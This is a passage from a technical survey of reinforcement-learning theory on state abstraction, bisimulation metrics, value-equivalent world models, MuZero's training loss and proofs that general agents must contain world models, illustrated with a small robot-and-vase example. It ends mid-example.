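Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, argue that real environments almost never have perfect symmetry. A robot's joint limits, an obstacle or the design of the reward may break the symmetry in some places but not others. Even a local break can affect values everywhere. In the corridor where only cell 5 gives a reward, averaging the rewards over the mirror symmetry gives 0.5 at each end. Only the two end rewards are wrong, but the resulting optimal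 values are wrong in all five cells. Chang and colleagues prove that the error in the optimal action values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest bound on the one-step error, which is a factor of 10 when γ = 0.9.

Chang and colleagues train two predictors of what each action will do, one constrained by the symmetry and one unconstrained. Where their predictions differ greatly, the agent switches to a network that isn't constrained by the symmetry. They report better results than with strictly or approximately symmetric networks on grid-world, locomotion and manipulation tasks. The designer still has to propose a symmetry, but it doesn't have to hold everywhere.

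### Learning the symmetry with continuous actions

An agent can also learn the maps f and gₛ. Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, do this for robots and other systems with continuous states and actions. The lifting formula fails here because it divides by the number of actions with the same image, which can be infinite. Panangaden and colleagues instead require that, for any set of abstract actions, the lifted policy's probability of choosing an action that maps into the set equals the abstract policy's probability of choosing from the set. They prove that such a lifted policy exists under mild conditions, but the proof doesn't show how to construct it.

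They also prove that an agent can improve its policy by working in the small MDP. Policy-gradient methods repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that increases expected reward, and with an exact homomorphism the small MDP gives the correct direction for the original one. For deterministic policies, the proof requires a locally invertible action map, which can relabel actions but can't reduce the number of action dimensions. The result for stochastic policies doesn't have this restriction. For example, if a car has to climb a hill that is the same across its width, sideways movement is irrelevant and a two-dimensional action can become one-dimensional.

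The resulting algorithm learns the maps from observed rewards and transitions while it learns the policy. Panangaden and colleagues tested it on 14 control tasks that use camera images as input, with 10 training runs per task. Overall, the deterministic version did slightly better than DrQ-v2, a strong method that doesn't use homomorphisms, and the stochastic version did about as well as DrQ-v2. The advantage was clearest on tasks with obvious symmetries, such as swinging up a pendulum. On harder tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run, the algorithm did about as well as DrQ-v2 or slightly worse. The stochastic version did better than the deterministic one on the hill task and on rotating a cylinder or an ellipsoid, where the symmetry is continuous.

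For the pendulum, the learned map assigned matching abstract actions to mirror-image states and actions, as the theory requires. Panangaden and colleagues also reused the learned map on other tasks in the same domain and found that it did not impair transfer. Since the map depends on the reward, that result may hold only for tasks with similar symmetries.

A symmetry reduces exploration less when the agent has to learn it. An agent that knows the corridor is symmetric can explore one half and apply what it learns to the other, but without that knowledge it has to visit both ends to find out whether they give the same reward.

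## Proofs about approximate merging and the value it can cost

Two states can be bisimilar only if their rewards are exactly equal, so even a tiny difference separates them. Suppose the robot in the house with the vase and the lamp earns 1 per step in room B and loses only 0.01 per step while the vase is broken. Each combination of room and vase condition has a different reward, so the coarsest bisimulation has 4 classes, as it does when the penalty is 1. There would still be 4 classes with a penalty of one billionth, but there are only 2 with no penalty.

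*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first appeared in 2004) gives an example with four states and one action. If every state has zero reward, all four are bisimilar. If one state has a slightly positive reward, it forms a class of its own, and any two of the others are bisimilar only if they have exactly the same probability of moving to it. Probabilities estimated from data will almost never match exactly, so a learning agent that required bisimulation would merge very few states. Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between states.

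### The bisimulation metric

The distance between states s and t combines the difference in their immediate rewards with the difference in where their actions lead:

d(s, t) = the largest value, over all actions a, of |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a))

This version measures distance in units of reward. Castro (2019) also uses it in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. Ferns and colleagues rescale the distance to lie between 0 and 1.

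W is the transport distance (also called the Kantorovich or Wasserstein distance) that Taylor and colleagues use in their metric for homomorphisms. It measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into another. Moving probability p from state u to state v adds p × d(u, v) to the total, and W is the smallest possible total. For example, the detour takes the robot from room A to room B with probability 0.8 and leaves it in A with probability 0.2. From room B, it takes the robot to A with probability 0.8 and leaves it in B with probability 0.2. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 in each room, so only the remaining 0.6 has to move. If the rooms are 10 apart, W is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

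Because d appears inside W, the computation starts with all distances at zero and updates them repeatedly, as it does for homomorphisms. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the distances converge to a unique fixed point. There, two states have distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

A simpler measure, total variation, depends only on how much probability the two distributions place on different states, however similar those states are. If the robot waits in room B, an intact vase stays intact and a broken one stays broken, so the next states are always different. Under a metric based on total variation, the distance between the two cases would be 9.1, out of a possible 10.1, even though their rewards differ by only 0.01 per step.

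The transport distance is slow to compute because each pass solves a transport problem for every action and every pair of states. In *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2012; first published in 2006), computing the metric for a 36-state grid world with γ = 0.9 took 41 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for total variation. The exact computation failed on a 100-state grid. Estimating each distribution from ten samples worked on that grid, and on the smaller problems it gave merged models almost as accurate as those from the exact metric.

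### Why the metric limits differences in value

Ferns and colleagues proved that the optimal values of two states can't differ by more than the distance between them:

|V∗(s) − V∗(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

The proof runs value iteration and the computation of the metric side by side, both starting from zero. The inductive hypothesis is that after some number of passes, the current values of any two states differ by no more than their current distance. The next Bellman update adds a reward, which contributes at most |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| to the difference, and a discounted average over next states. An optimal transport plan turns one next-state distribution into the other. Moving a unit of probability from u to v changes the average value by at most d(u, v), so the whole plan changes it by at most W. The new values therefore differ by no more than the new distance, and the same holds in the limit.

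For the robot with the small penalty and γ = 0.9, the distance between an intact and a broken vase in the same room is 0.01 after one pass, 0.019 after two and 0.0271 after three. It converges to 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. In room B, this equals the difference in optimal value, since the robot waits there forever, which is worth 10 with an intact vase and 9.9 with a broken one.

Unlike the exact partition, the metric depends on the size of the penalty and on the discount factor. With a penalty of 1, the distance between the intact-vase and broken-vase states would be 10. With the small penalty, raising γ to 0.99 would increase the distance from 0.1 to 1, so a more patient robot has more reason to track the vase. Reversing the sign of the reward still changes nothing, so two agents with opposite goals have the same distances between states, because the metric uses only absolute differences.

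### Why the metric is often too large

In room A, the distance between the states with an intact and a broken vase is also 0.1, but their optimal values differ by only 0.01 (8.91 and 8.90). Because the penalty is so small, the robot does best to walk to room B and break the vase on the way, so the vase's condition affects only one step of reward.

Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, describe the metric as a game, which makes this gap easier to understand. A challenger chooses an action to expose a difference between the two states. A matcher then pairs the possible next states of one with those of the other, trying to keep later differences small. At each step the challenger collects the difference in reward, and the distance is the discounted total when both play optimally. In room A, the challenger waits, because waiting preserves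 the difference between the vases and lets it collect 0.01 at every step. The robot would never wait there, since it earns nothing in room A.

The distance between two states can exceed the difference in their optimal values by an arbitrarily large amount. Castro gives an example of two states that both have an optimal value of 10K, where K can be any positive number, but are 10K apart because the rewarding action has a different label in each. Taylor and colleagues' metric gives these states a distance of zero because it can match an action in one state with a different action in the other. However, Castro points out that their metric is still affected by actions that no sensible agent would choose.

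Without discounting, the challenger could collect 0.01 forever and the original metric would be infinite. Zurek and colleagues construct one-directional versions of it that stay finite if, roughly, the agent can travel between any two states that it could keep visiting. The robot's house does not meet this condition, because nothing can repair a broken vase.

### How much reward a merger can lose

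A small distance shows that two states have similar values. It doesn't immediately show how well an agent will do if it merges them, plans in the merged MDP and follows the resulting policy. Abel and colleagues prove bounds on that loss. If merged states have optimal action values within ε of each other, the loss from any starting state is at most:

2ε/(1 − γ)²

The proof first bounds the error in the merged MDP's action values. Averaging over the states in a block introduces an error of up to ε, which accumulates over time steps during planning, so the action values can be wrong by up to ε/(1 − γ). The planner may then overestimate a bad action and underestimate the best one, each by up to that amount, and so choose an action that is worse by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). It may make such a mistake at every time step, which multiplies the bound by another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

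With γ = 0.9, the bound is 200ε. If the robot with the small penalty ignores the vase, the largest difference in action values within a block is 0.1, so the bound is 20, although no policy in this house could lose more than 10.1. The actual loss is zero, because the optimal policy in the merged MDP is still to walk to room B and wait there, which is optimal with or without a record of the vase. Ignoring the vase causes a loss only when the penalty exceeds about 0.024, which makes the detour the better route. At a penalty of 0.03, the loss is about 0.05 and the bound is 60.

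Abel and colleagues' bound for states with similar rewards and transitions is looser still:

2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³

Here |S| is the number of states, and ε limits the differences in reward and in the probability of reaching each block. For the robot's 8 states and an ε of 0.01, the bound on the loss is about 146. These bounds show that the loss approaches zero as ε does, but they are of little help in judging how much merging is safe in a particular environment.

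Ferns and colleagues instead bound the error in the merged MDP's predicted values. Their bound uses the average distance within a block. For the robot, the bound is 0.5, but the true error is at most 0.05.

In Abel and colleagues' experiments, the effect of merging depended on the task. In a version of the taxi problem with γ = 0.95, merging did not reduce performance until ε reached about 0.025, after which performance fell sharply. They attribute the drop to the task having a single goal, since an agent that loses a distinction it needs to reach that goal earns nothing. In randomly generated MDPs with 100 states, no two states had identical optimal action values, so exact merging was impossible. Performance declined gradually as ε grew because many policies were nearly optimal. Abel and colleagues solved each MDP before merging its states, so the experiments show how much compression is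 possible but not how an agent could find it with little computation.

### Metrics tied to one policy

Castro's alternative removes the challenger's choice of action. It compares two states only under a given policy π:

dπ(s, t) = |Rπ(s) − Rπ(t)| + γ W(Pπ(· | s), Pπ(· | t))

Rπ and Pπ are the expected reward and the distribution of next states when the agent follows π. Castro proves that dπ limits the difference in the two states' values under π. For the robot with the small penalty, using the optimal policy removes all the slack:

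| States compared | Difference in optimal value | Bisimulation metric | Metric for the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room B, vase intact or broken | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Room A, vase intact or broken | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Vase intact, room A or room B | 1.09 | 10 | 1.09 |

However, an agent doesn't know the optimal policy when it starts learning, and the guarantee covers only the policy used to compute the distances. Suppose the penalty is 1 and the robot still walks at every step. Any intact vase breaks immediately, so the distance between intact and broken is only 1, even though the optimal values in room B differ by 10. A robot that merged states based on its early, clumsy behaviour could lose the distinction it needs to behave better.

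The MICo distance, a later variant, also avoids the shipping problem. It draws one next state from each distribution independently and averages the distance between them. This takes much less computation and still limits differences in value under π, but a state with random outcomes can have a positive distance from itself. Networks trained with MICo learned features that matched a reduced version of the distance, which subtracts half of each state's self-distance.

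Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, explain this reduced distance by starting from similarity. Their kernel k gives two states a high score if they have similar rewards and lead to similar states. With rewards between −1 and 1, it satisfies:

k(s, t) = 1 − ½ |Rπ(s) − Rπ(t)| + γ × the average of k over independently drawn next states

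They prove that k(s, s) + k(t, t) − 2k(s, t) equals the reduced MICo distance. A kernel corresponds to a way of placing the states as vectors, so a network can in principle represent these distances. The number of dimensions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of distinct states. By their formula, about 440 dimensions are enough to keep every distance among a million states within 50 per cent of its true value.

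The reduced distance no longer bounds differences in value by itself. Suppose one state leads with equal probability to a terminal state with reward 1 or one with reward 0, while another always leads to the terminal state with reward 0. With γ = 0.9, their values differ by 0.45, but their reduced distance is only 0.225. Castro and colleagues restore the bound by adding √2σ/(1 − γ), where σ² is the largest variance in the next state's reward. This correction is zero if transitions are deterministic. In this example it is about 7.1, although 0.225 would be enough.

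### When rewards are rare

If every state has the same reward, merging them all is correct, because every policy is equally good. Merging them becomes a problem when rewards exist but the agent hasn't found them yet. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) proves that when all observed rewards are zero, a network can perfectly satisfy a policy-dependent training objective by giving every state the same latent vector. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, warn that this can obstruct the search for a better policy. An earlier guarantee that policy-dependent bisimulation metrics converge assumed that the policy keeps improving, but an agent that represents every state identically may be unable to improve its policy.

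The original metric does not collapse completely, because it takes every action into account, including those that would lead to the reward. But it shrinks quickly as states get further from the reward. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, if two states are both at least 100 steps from any reward, the metric between them is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰ × 10, or less than 0.0003. An agent that merged all states within 0.001 of each other would lose track of its position in this region, which it would need to find the way out.

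*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces observed rewards with predicted ones, which keeps distances positive where the reward is zero. Its proof that the distance bounds value differences assumes that the predictions are correct on average. Under that assumption, where the true reward is zero everywhere nearby, the remaining distances would reflect prediction errors, so they could separate states without identifying the distinctions that matter.

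### A dial between detail and value

A fixed tolerance still sorts states into hard blocks, with each state either in or out. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* uses soft abstractions instead, which assign each state to several abstract states with different probabilities and do the same for actions. The method comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory concerned with how much detail a compressed signal can lose. It chooses the abstraction that minimises:

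(information kept about states) + λ × (information kept about actions) + β × (average distortion)

Distortion is the distance between a state-action pair and the pair that represents it after compression, measured as the difference in reward plus the discounted transport distance. The weight λ sets how strongly to compress actions, and β controls how detailed the abstraction is, with higher values favouring more detail.

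In the robot's house, recording whether the vase is broken takes one bit if intact and broken vases are equally common. With the penalty of 0.01, ignoring the vase causes an average distortion of 0.035, assuming all states and actions are equally frequent. If the only options are to record the vase's condition or ignore it, recording it is worthwhile once β exceeds about 29. With a penalty of 1, the threshold falls to about 0.29.

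The paper also proposes a rule for adjusting how coarse the abstraction is during planning. The paper proves that the error in the estimated values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of two terms: how far the agent is from solving the abstract problem, and how much the abstraction distorts the real one. While the first term is larger, the agent benefits from more planning rather than a finer abstraction. It therefore starts with a coarse abstraction and refines it when the first term has fallen to the size of the second.

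The paper tests the rule on three small tasks: navigating four connected rooms, the taxi problem, and DoorKey, in which the agent must fetch a key to open a door. The table shows how much each abstraction retained when the agent first performed optimally. A value of 1 means the abstraction kept every state-action pair distinct.

| Task | Bisimulation | MDP homomorphism | Adaptive abstraction | State part | Action part |
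|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Taxi | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| DoorKey | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Exact bisimulation did not compress any of the tasks. The adaptive abstraction could discard more than either exact method because it only had to support an optimal policy, whereas the exact methods preserve all the optimal values. In Four Rooms most of the compression came from merging states, and in the taxi problem most came from merging actions, since picking up and dropping off a passenger matter only in a few places.

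The guarantee on value depends on the worst distortion in any state, but the method minimises an average over the agent's experience. The abstraction can therefore drop rare distinctions even when ignoring them loses a lot of value. If only 1 per cent of the vases the robot encountered were intact, β would have to be about four times as high before the abstraction kept track of them, although breaking one would lose just as much value.

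## Proofs about world models that only need to predict value

An agent can simplify its world model without merging any states. Suppose the robot in the house with the vase and the lamp keeps all 8 states separate, but its model predicts that the lamp will be on and the vase intact whatever the robot does. If the robot earns reward only for being in room B, it still plans the fastest route there, because the errors don't affect any value the planner computes. The reward determines how wrong a model can be before plans get worse, just as it determines which states can be merged safely.

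### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare models by their Bellman updates. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the update is:

T_π v(s) = Σ π(a | s) [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)]

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner sum over next states. A learned model has its own rewards and transition probabilities, and putting them into the formula gives the model's version of the update. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and every function in those sets.

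For functions that depend only on the room, updates use only the probability of reaching each room, so the robot's faulty model gives the same updates as the true one. When the reward also depends only on the room, value iteration that starts from zero produces only such functions, so the planner arrives at the same values and policy with either model. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that if Bellman updates never lead outside the weighted sums of the chosen functions, any equivalent model gives the same solution as the true one.

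Adding a policy or a function can only remove models from the equivalent set, and the true model always stays in it. With all policies and all functions, only the true model remains. For example, under the policy that always walks, updating the function that is zero everywhere gives the reward for walking. Updating a function that is 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere then gives the probability that walking leads to that state. If the agent can't represent the true model, no model it can represent is equivalent for all policies and functions.

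A model that agrees with the environment on a few policies and functions also agrees on many others. The update for any policy is a weighted average of the updates for "always walk", "always detour" and "always wait", so agreement on these three policies implies agreement on all policies. If the agent already knows the rewards, agreement on several functions also implies agreement on every weighted sum of them.

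### How fast the set of equivalent models shrinks

The dimension of the equivalent set measures its size as the number of quantities that can vary independently within it. With S states and A actions, a transition model has SA probability distributions, each with S − 1 free entries because its probabilities sum to 1. The robot's house has S = 8 and A = 3, so the set of all possible transition models has 8 × 3 × 7 = 168 dimensions.

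Suppose the agent knows the rewards and requires equivalence for m independent policies and k independent functions. Policies are independent here if none is a state-by-state combination of the others. Grimm and colleagues prove that the equivalent models then have a dimension of at most:

S(SA − mk)

With m = 3, the bound is 192 − 24k. Each further function lowers it by 24, one for each combination of state and action, and it reaches zero at k = 8. At k = 1 the bound is 168, which is uninformative because a free model has no more than 168 dimensions anyway. The proof doesn't use the fact that probabilities sum to 1. If the single function isn't constant, it does rule out models, and using that fact lowers the bound to 144. If the function is constant, the bound of 168 is exact, because a constant has the same average under any probabilities.

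The table applies the bound to the functions that value iteration can produce under each reward in the house. Reward 1 is positive while the agent is in room B, reward 2 is the same but subtracts 1 while the vase is broken, and reward 3 is positive while the lamp is on.

| Reward | Independent functions (k) | Bound | Actual dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 168 | 168 |
| Reward 1 | 2 | 144 | 96 |
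| Reward 3 | 2 | 144 | 144 |
| Reward 2 | 4 | 96 | 32 |
| Rewards 1, 2 and 3 | 5 | 72 | 8 |
| Every possible reward | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The actual dimension is often smaller than the bound because probabilities can't be negative. For example, if walking from room A is certain to reach room B, a model that predicts this correctly must give every state in room A zero probability.

A robot that has to be ready for rewards 1, 2 and 3 can't merge any of its 8 states, but its model still has 8 free dimensions, which concern how the lamp and the detour are correlated. The model could wrongly predict that the detour succeeds more often on steps when the lamp comes on, and plans for all three rewards would be unaffected as long as the overall probability of each event is right. So a set of rewards can rule out all merging without requiring a fully correct model.

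Agents with different rewards can therefore plan perfectly with models that contradict each other. A robot with reward 1 can be wrong about the lamp, and a robot with reward 3 can be wrong about the rooms. They could also use the same model, since the true model works for both.

### Why maximum-likelihood training can miss an equivalent model

The usual way to train a model is maximum likelihood, which picks the model that makes the observed transitions most probable. With unlimited data and a model class that includes the true model, this method finds it. Problems arise when the agent can represent only simpler models.

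Grimm and colleagues illustrate this with three states. Every arrival in state 1 earns a reward of 1, and every action in states 2 and 3 leads to state 1, so states 2 and 3 have the same value. In state 1 the agent chooses between actions a and b, and the better action is the one more likely to keep it there. The agent's models, however, must always give states 1 and 3 equal probability. The numbers below are one case of this kind:

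| Model | Action a: probabilities of states 1, 2, 3 | Action b: probabilities of states 1, 2, 3 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | a |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | b |
| Value equivalent | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | a |

Maximum likelihood matches the probability of state 2 exactly and splits the rest evenly. Only the probability of state 1 affects value, but maximum likelihood gets it wrong in order to reduce confusion between states 2 and 3. It does so even though the model class contains a model that is exactly value-equivalent to the environment.

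Value equivalence can also help when no exactly equivalent model exists. In another of the paper's cases, the true probability of staying in state 1 is 0.6 under action a and 0.4 under action b. The closest probability the restricted models can give for action a is 0.5, which still makes a the better choice. Maximum likelihood gives a probability of 0.3 for action a, so the agent chooses b.

Grimm and colleagues restricted the capacity of models for a four-room grid, a ball-catching game and a cart-and-pole task. Training for value equivalence generally led to better policies than standard training, especially when the restrictions were tight. Someone has to choose the functions for this method. In some experiments they used the values of random policies, and in others they used functions that the agent's own value estimator could represent.

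### Proper value equivalence

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to choose functions. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same value in the model as in the environment, from every state. It is called "proper" because each policy is tested only on its own true value function, whereas ordinary value equivalence tests every chosen policy on every chosen function.

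Proper value equivalence is a much weaker requirement than ordinary value equivalence for all functions. For example, suppose an agent moves around a loop of three states and has only one action, which takes it to the next state. It earns 1 on leaving state 1 and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the states have values of about 3.69, 2.99 and 3.32. A model could instead have the agent stay where it is and receive one tenth of the current state's value at every step, which is 0.369 in state 1. The discounted total from each state would still equal that state's true value, so the model is properly value equivalent, even though it gets every transition and every reward wrong. Ordinary value equivalence for all functions would rule it out.

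Grimm and colleagues also used sampled policies to train models to be properly value equivalent to a four-room grid. One of these models contained many diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow, but its errors balanced out so that the values stayed the same.

If a model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, its optimal policy is also optimal in the environment. If it weren't, some other deterministic policy would have a higher value in the environment. Because both policies have the same values in the model as in the environment, the other policy would also have a higher value in the model, which contradicts the first policy being optimal there. Leaving out even one deterministic policy removes the guarantee, since that policy might be the only optimal one.

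The choice of policies still matters. If the set includes policies that use irrelevant details, as the set of all deterministic policies does, the model must predict those details. For example, the robot with reward 1 could follow the rule "in room A, walk if the lamp is on and otherwise wait; in room B, wait". With γ = 0.9, this policy is worth about 7.36 from room A with the lamp off, but 8.1 in the faulty model, where the lamp always comes on at the next step. That model is properly value equivalent for policies that depend only on the room but not for all policies, even though the robot has no reason to use the lamp.

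Values are also only averages, so a model can be properly value equivalent even if it replaces an even chance of 10 or 0 with a guaranteed 5. An agent that wants to avoid bad outcomes needs to distinguish the two. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies models for such agents.

### Allowing for errors

Like bisimulation, both definitions require exact equality. In 2022, Grimm, Barreto and Singh proposed approximate value equivalence, which replaces the equalities with error tolerances.

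Suppose that, for every deterministic policy, one update in the model changes the policy's true value function by at most a tolerance ε in any state. The errors accumulate as they do with merged states, so the model's value for each policy is within ε/(1 − γ) of the truth, and planning with the model loses at most twice that. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2. The weakness of this argument is that the condition must hold for every deterministic policy, and there are 3⁸ = 6,561 of them even in the robot's small house.

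### How MuZero learns its model

MuZero, the game-playing program from DeepMind, is the best-known system to which researchers have applied this theory. It has three learned parts:

1. An encoder turns the current observation into a latent state.
2. A dynamics network takes a latent state and an action, and outputs the next latent state and a predicted reward.
3. A prediction network takes a latent state and outputs a value and a policy.

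To choose a move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible sequences of actions one at a time and returns more often to the promising ones. The search runs entirely on latent states. It uses the predicted policy to guide which actions to try, and the predicted rewards and values to estimate how good each sequence is. MuZero then favours the actions that the search tried most often.

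For training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, encodes the first observation and applies the dynamics network repeatedly, using the actions that it really took. In the Atari experiments by Grimm and colleagues, this continues for five steps. At each step, three losses compare the predictions with targets:

- The reward loss compares the predicted reward with the reward the agent received.
- The value loss compares the predicted value with the discounted sum of the next n real rewards, plus the discounted value that the search estimated n steps later.
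- The policy loss compares the predicted action probabilities with the share of visits that the search gave each action.

None of these losses requires the latent state to reproduce the next observation, or even to match the encoder's output for it. The latent state only has to support the right rewards, values and policies. It may well contain more, but researchers can find that out only by inspecting trained agents. The reward loss requires more than proper value equivalence does. The frozen version of the three-state loop would fail it, because that model predicts a reward of 0.369 where the agent receives 1.

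### What the proof says about MuZero

Grimm and colleagues prove the following for a simplified version of MuZero's loss:

C × (average loss) ≥ (proper value-equivalence loss)²

The right-hand side measures how far several updates in the model move the true value function of the agent's current policy. It is zero if the model is properly value equivalent for that policy.

The proof has two steps. First, the average of squared errors is never less than the square of the average error, so a small loss on individual samples means that the model's expected rewards and values are close to the real ones. Second, adding up these differences gives an upper bound on the proper value-equivalence loss. This step assumes that the value network's largest error in any state is at most g times its typical error in the states the policy visits.

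The constant C can be very large. With γ = 0.997 and five model steps, as in the Atari experiments, and with n = 5, the paper's formula gives a C of at least 18,000. An average loss of 0.0001 would then guarantee only that the value-equivalence loss is below about 1.3. The guarantee becomes useful as the loss approaches zero, but in a random environment the loss can't reach zero because it includes the random variation in the rewards and value targets.

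The simplified version also differs from MuZero as people run it:

| In the proof | In MuZero as run |
|---|---|
| Squared errors between single numbers | Cross-entropy between distributions over a range of values (601 bins in the Atari experiments) |
| Reward and value losses | Reward, value and policy losses |
| The search's value estimate equals the network's | The two can differ |
| One fixed policy and the states it visits | A policy that changes throughout training |

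Grimm and colleagues argue that the first difference isn't essential. The last difference matters more, because the theorem about optimal planning requires proper value equivalence for all deterministic policies, while the result about MuZero covers only one. If the robot's policy is to wait in every state, a model can be properly value equivalent for that policy even if its predictions about walking are wrong, and a planner that relied on those predictions could choose badly. MuZero's actual loss tests the model on every action the agent takes, so the model may be better than the result about MuZero implies, but none of these theorems shows that MuZero's training produces a model that supports optimal planning.

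To address the gap between one policy and many, Grimm and colleagues stored 128 earlier value functions with their policies and trained the model to predict those values as well. On 57 Atari games, this version had better final scores overall (p = 0.044), though the results varied by game. In Alien, the average score rose from 38,698 to 52,821, but in Amidar it fell from 6,631 to 4,239. The extra targets also change what the latent state has to encode, and training experiments are needed to determine how much detail it absorbs as targets are added.

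### Value-aware losses and random models

The idea of training a model for the values it predicts is older than value equivalence. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski proposed value-aware model learning (VAML) in 2017. Their method considers a family of possible value functions and minimises the model's worst error across the family. As Grimm and colleagues note, Asadi and colleagues later showed that this is equivalent to minimising the transport distance, which bisimulation metrics also use. In 2018, Farahmand replaced the worst case with the agent's current value estimate V. The resulting method, IterVAML, minimises:

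(average V after a step in the model − average V after a step in the environment)²

If this is zero in every state, the model gives the correct Bellman update for V. But an agent usually sees one next state at a time and doesn't know the environment's average, so in practice it compares the value of a next state drawn from the model with the value of the one that occurred.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that this shortcut can favour a wrong model if the model itself makes random predictions. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, and the model gives the better state a probability of q. The two samples differ by 10 whenever one is the good state and the other is the bad one, so the expected loss is:

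100 × [0.2q + 0.8(1 − q)] = 80 − 60q

The correct model, which predicts success with probability q = 0.8, has a loss of 32. A model that predicts certain success has a loss of 20, so training leads to q = 1 and a predicted value of 10 instead of 8. More data doesn't help, because the loss includes the variance of the model's own predictions, and the easiest way to reduce that variance is to make the predictions deterministic.

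Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting an estimate of that variance. The estimate requires at least two samples from the model, which the agent can always draw. In the example, the corrected loss is lowest at q = 0.8.

A MuZero-style loss also trains the value function alongside the model, which causes a second problem. Even if the model is perfect, each state it samples is matched with a target from a real state drawn separately. In the example, the good and bad states both receive targets that average 8, so the agent learns a value of 8 for each and can't tell which one to aim for. Subtracting the variance corrects the average value but not the value of each state. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss for the model and training the value function separately with a standard method.

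Neither problem affects the original MuZero, even in a random environment, because its dynamics network is deterministic. The network can predict a single next latent state whose value is the average, which is 8 in the example. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a suitable deterministic model exists for one-step predictions if, among other things, the states form a connected continuum and the value function is continuous. If values vary continuously between 0 and 10, some state must be worth exactly 8. With only a few separate states, there might be none worth 8. The proof doesn't show that training will find the model.

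Many successors to MuZero add a loss that pulls the predicted latent state towards the encoding of the next observation. This lets the model learn before its value estimates are accurate, which helps when rewards are rare. But a deterministic model trained this way predicts the average of the possible next latent states, and the value of that average generally equals the average of the states' values only if the value function is linear. The extra loss can therefore conflict with the goal of predicting value. It also requires the model to capture features of the environment whether or not they affect the reward.

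Voelcker and colleagues tested the corrected losses on small random MDPs and on seven tasks in which a simulated humanoid or dog learns to move. In the small MDPs, the correction gave the most accurate values except when transitions were nearly deterministic. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved performance on the humanoid tasks and made less difference on the dog tasks. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic, possibly because stochastic predictions make it harder for the value estimates to exploit the model's errors.

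## Proofs that success at many goals requires a general world model

An agent with a single reward can plan perfectly with a world model that is wrong about everything that doesn't affect that reward. But if an agent has to succeed at many goals, an error that is harmless for one goal can ruin its plans for another. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by proving that if an agent does well enough at a large family of goals, an observer can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

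The result bears on an old dispute over whether intelligent behavior requires a world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently without representing it. Others often cite the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) for the claim that every good controller must model what it controls. According to Richens and colleagues, that theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, the controller's policy is deterministic, which is true even of a controller that does the same thing in every state. Their own theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works internally, so it also covers model-free agents.

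### The goals and the agent

The environment is a controlled Markov process, so it has no reward function. Instead, the agent receives a goal in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The simplest goals require the agent to reach a set of states, or of states and actions, either now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequence requires the agent to achieve several simple goals in order. An either-or goal requires it to complete any one of several sequences. The goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence.

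A "bounded goal-conditioned agent" has a failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth n. For every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability. If δ = 0.1 and the best policy achieves a goal 60 per cent of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 54 per cent of the time.

The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy.

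### Reading probabilities off the agent's choices

Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice is evidence about which option is more likely to work. Their proof uses either-or goals in which the option more likely to succeed depends on a single transition probability.

Take the robot that moves between rooms A and B, and suppose that an observer wants to know how often the detour from room A succeeds. The true probability is 0.8. The observer picks a number k and gives the robot a goal with two options:

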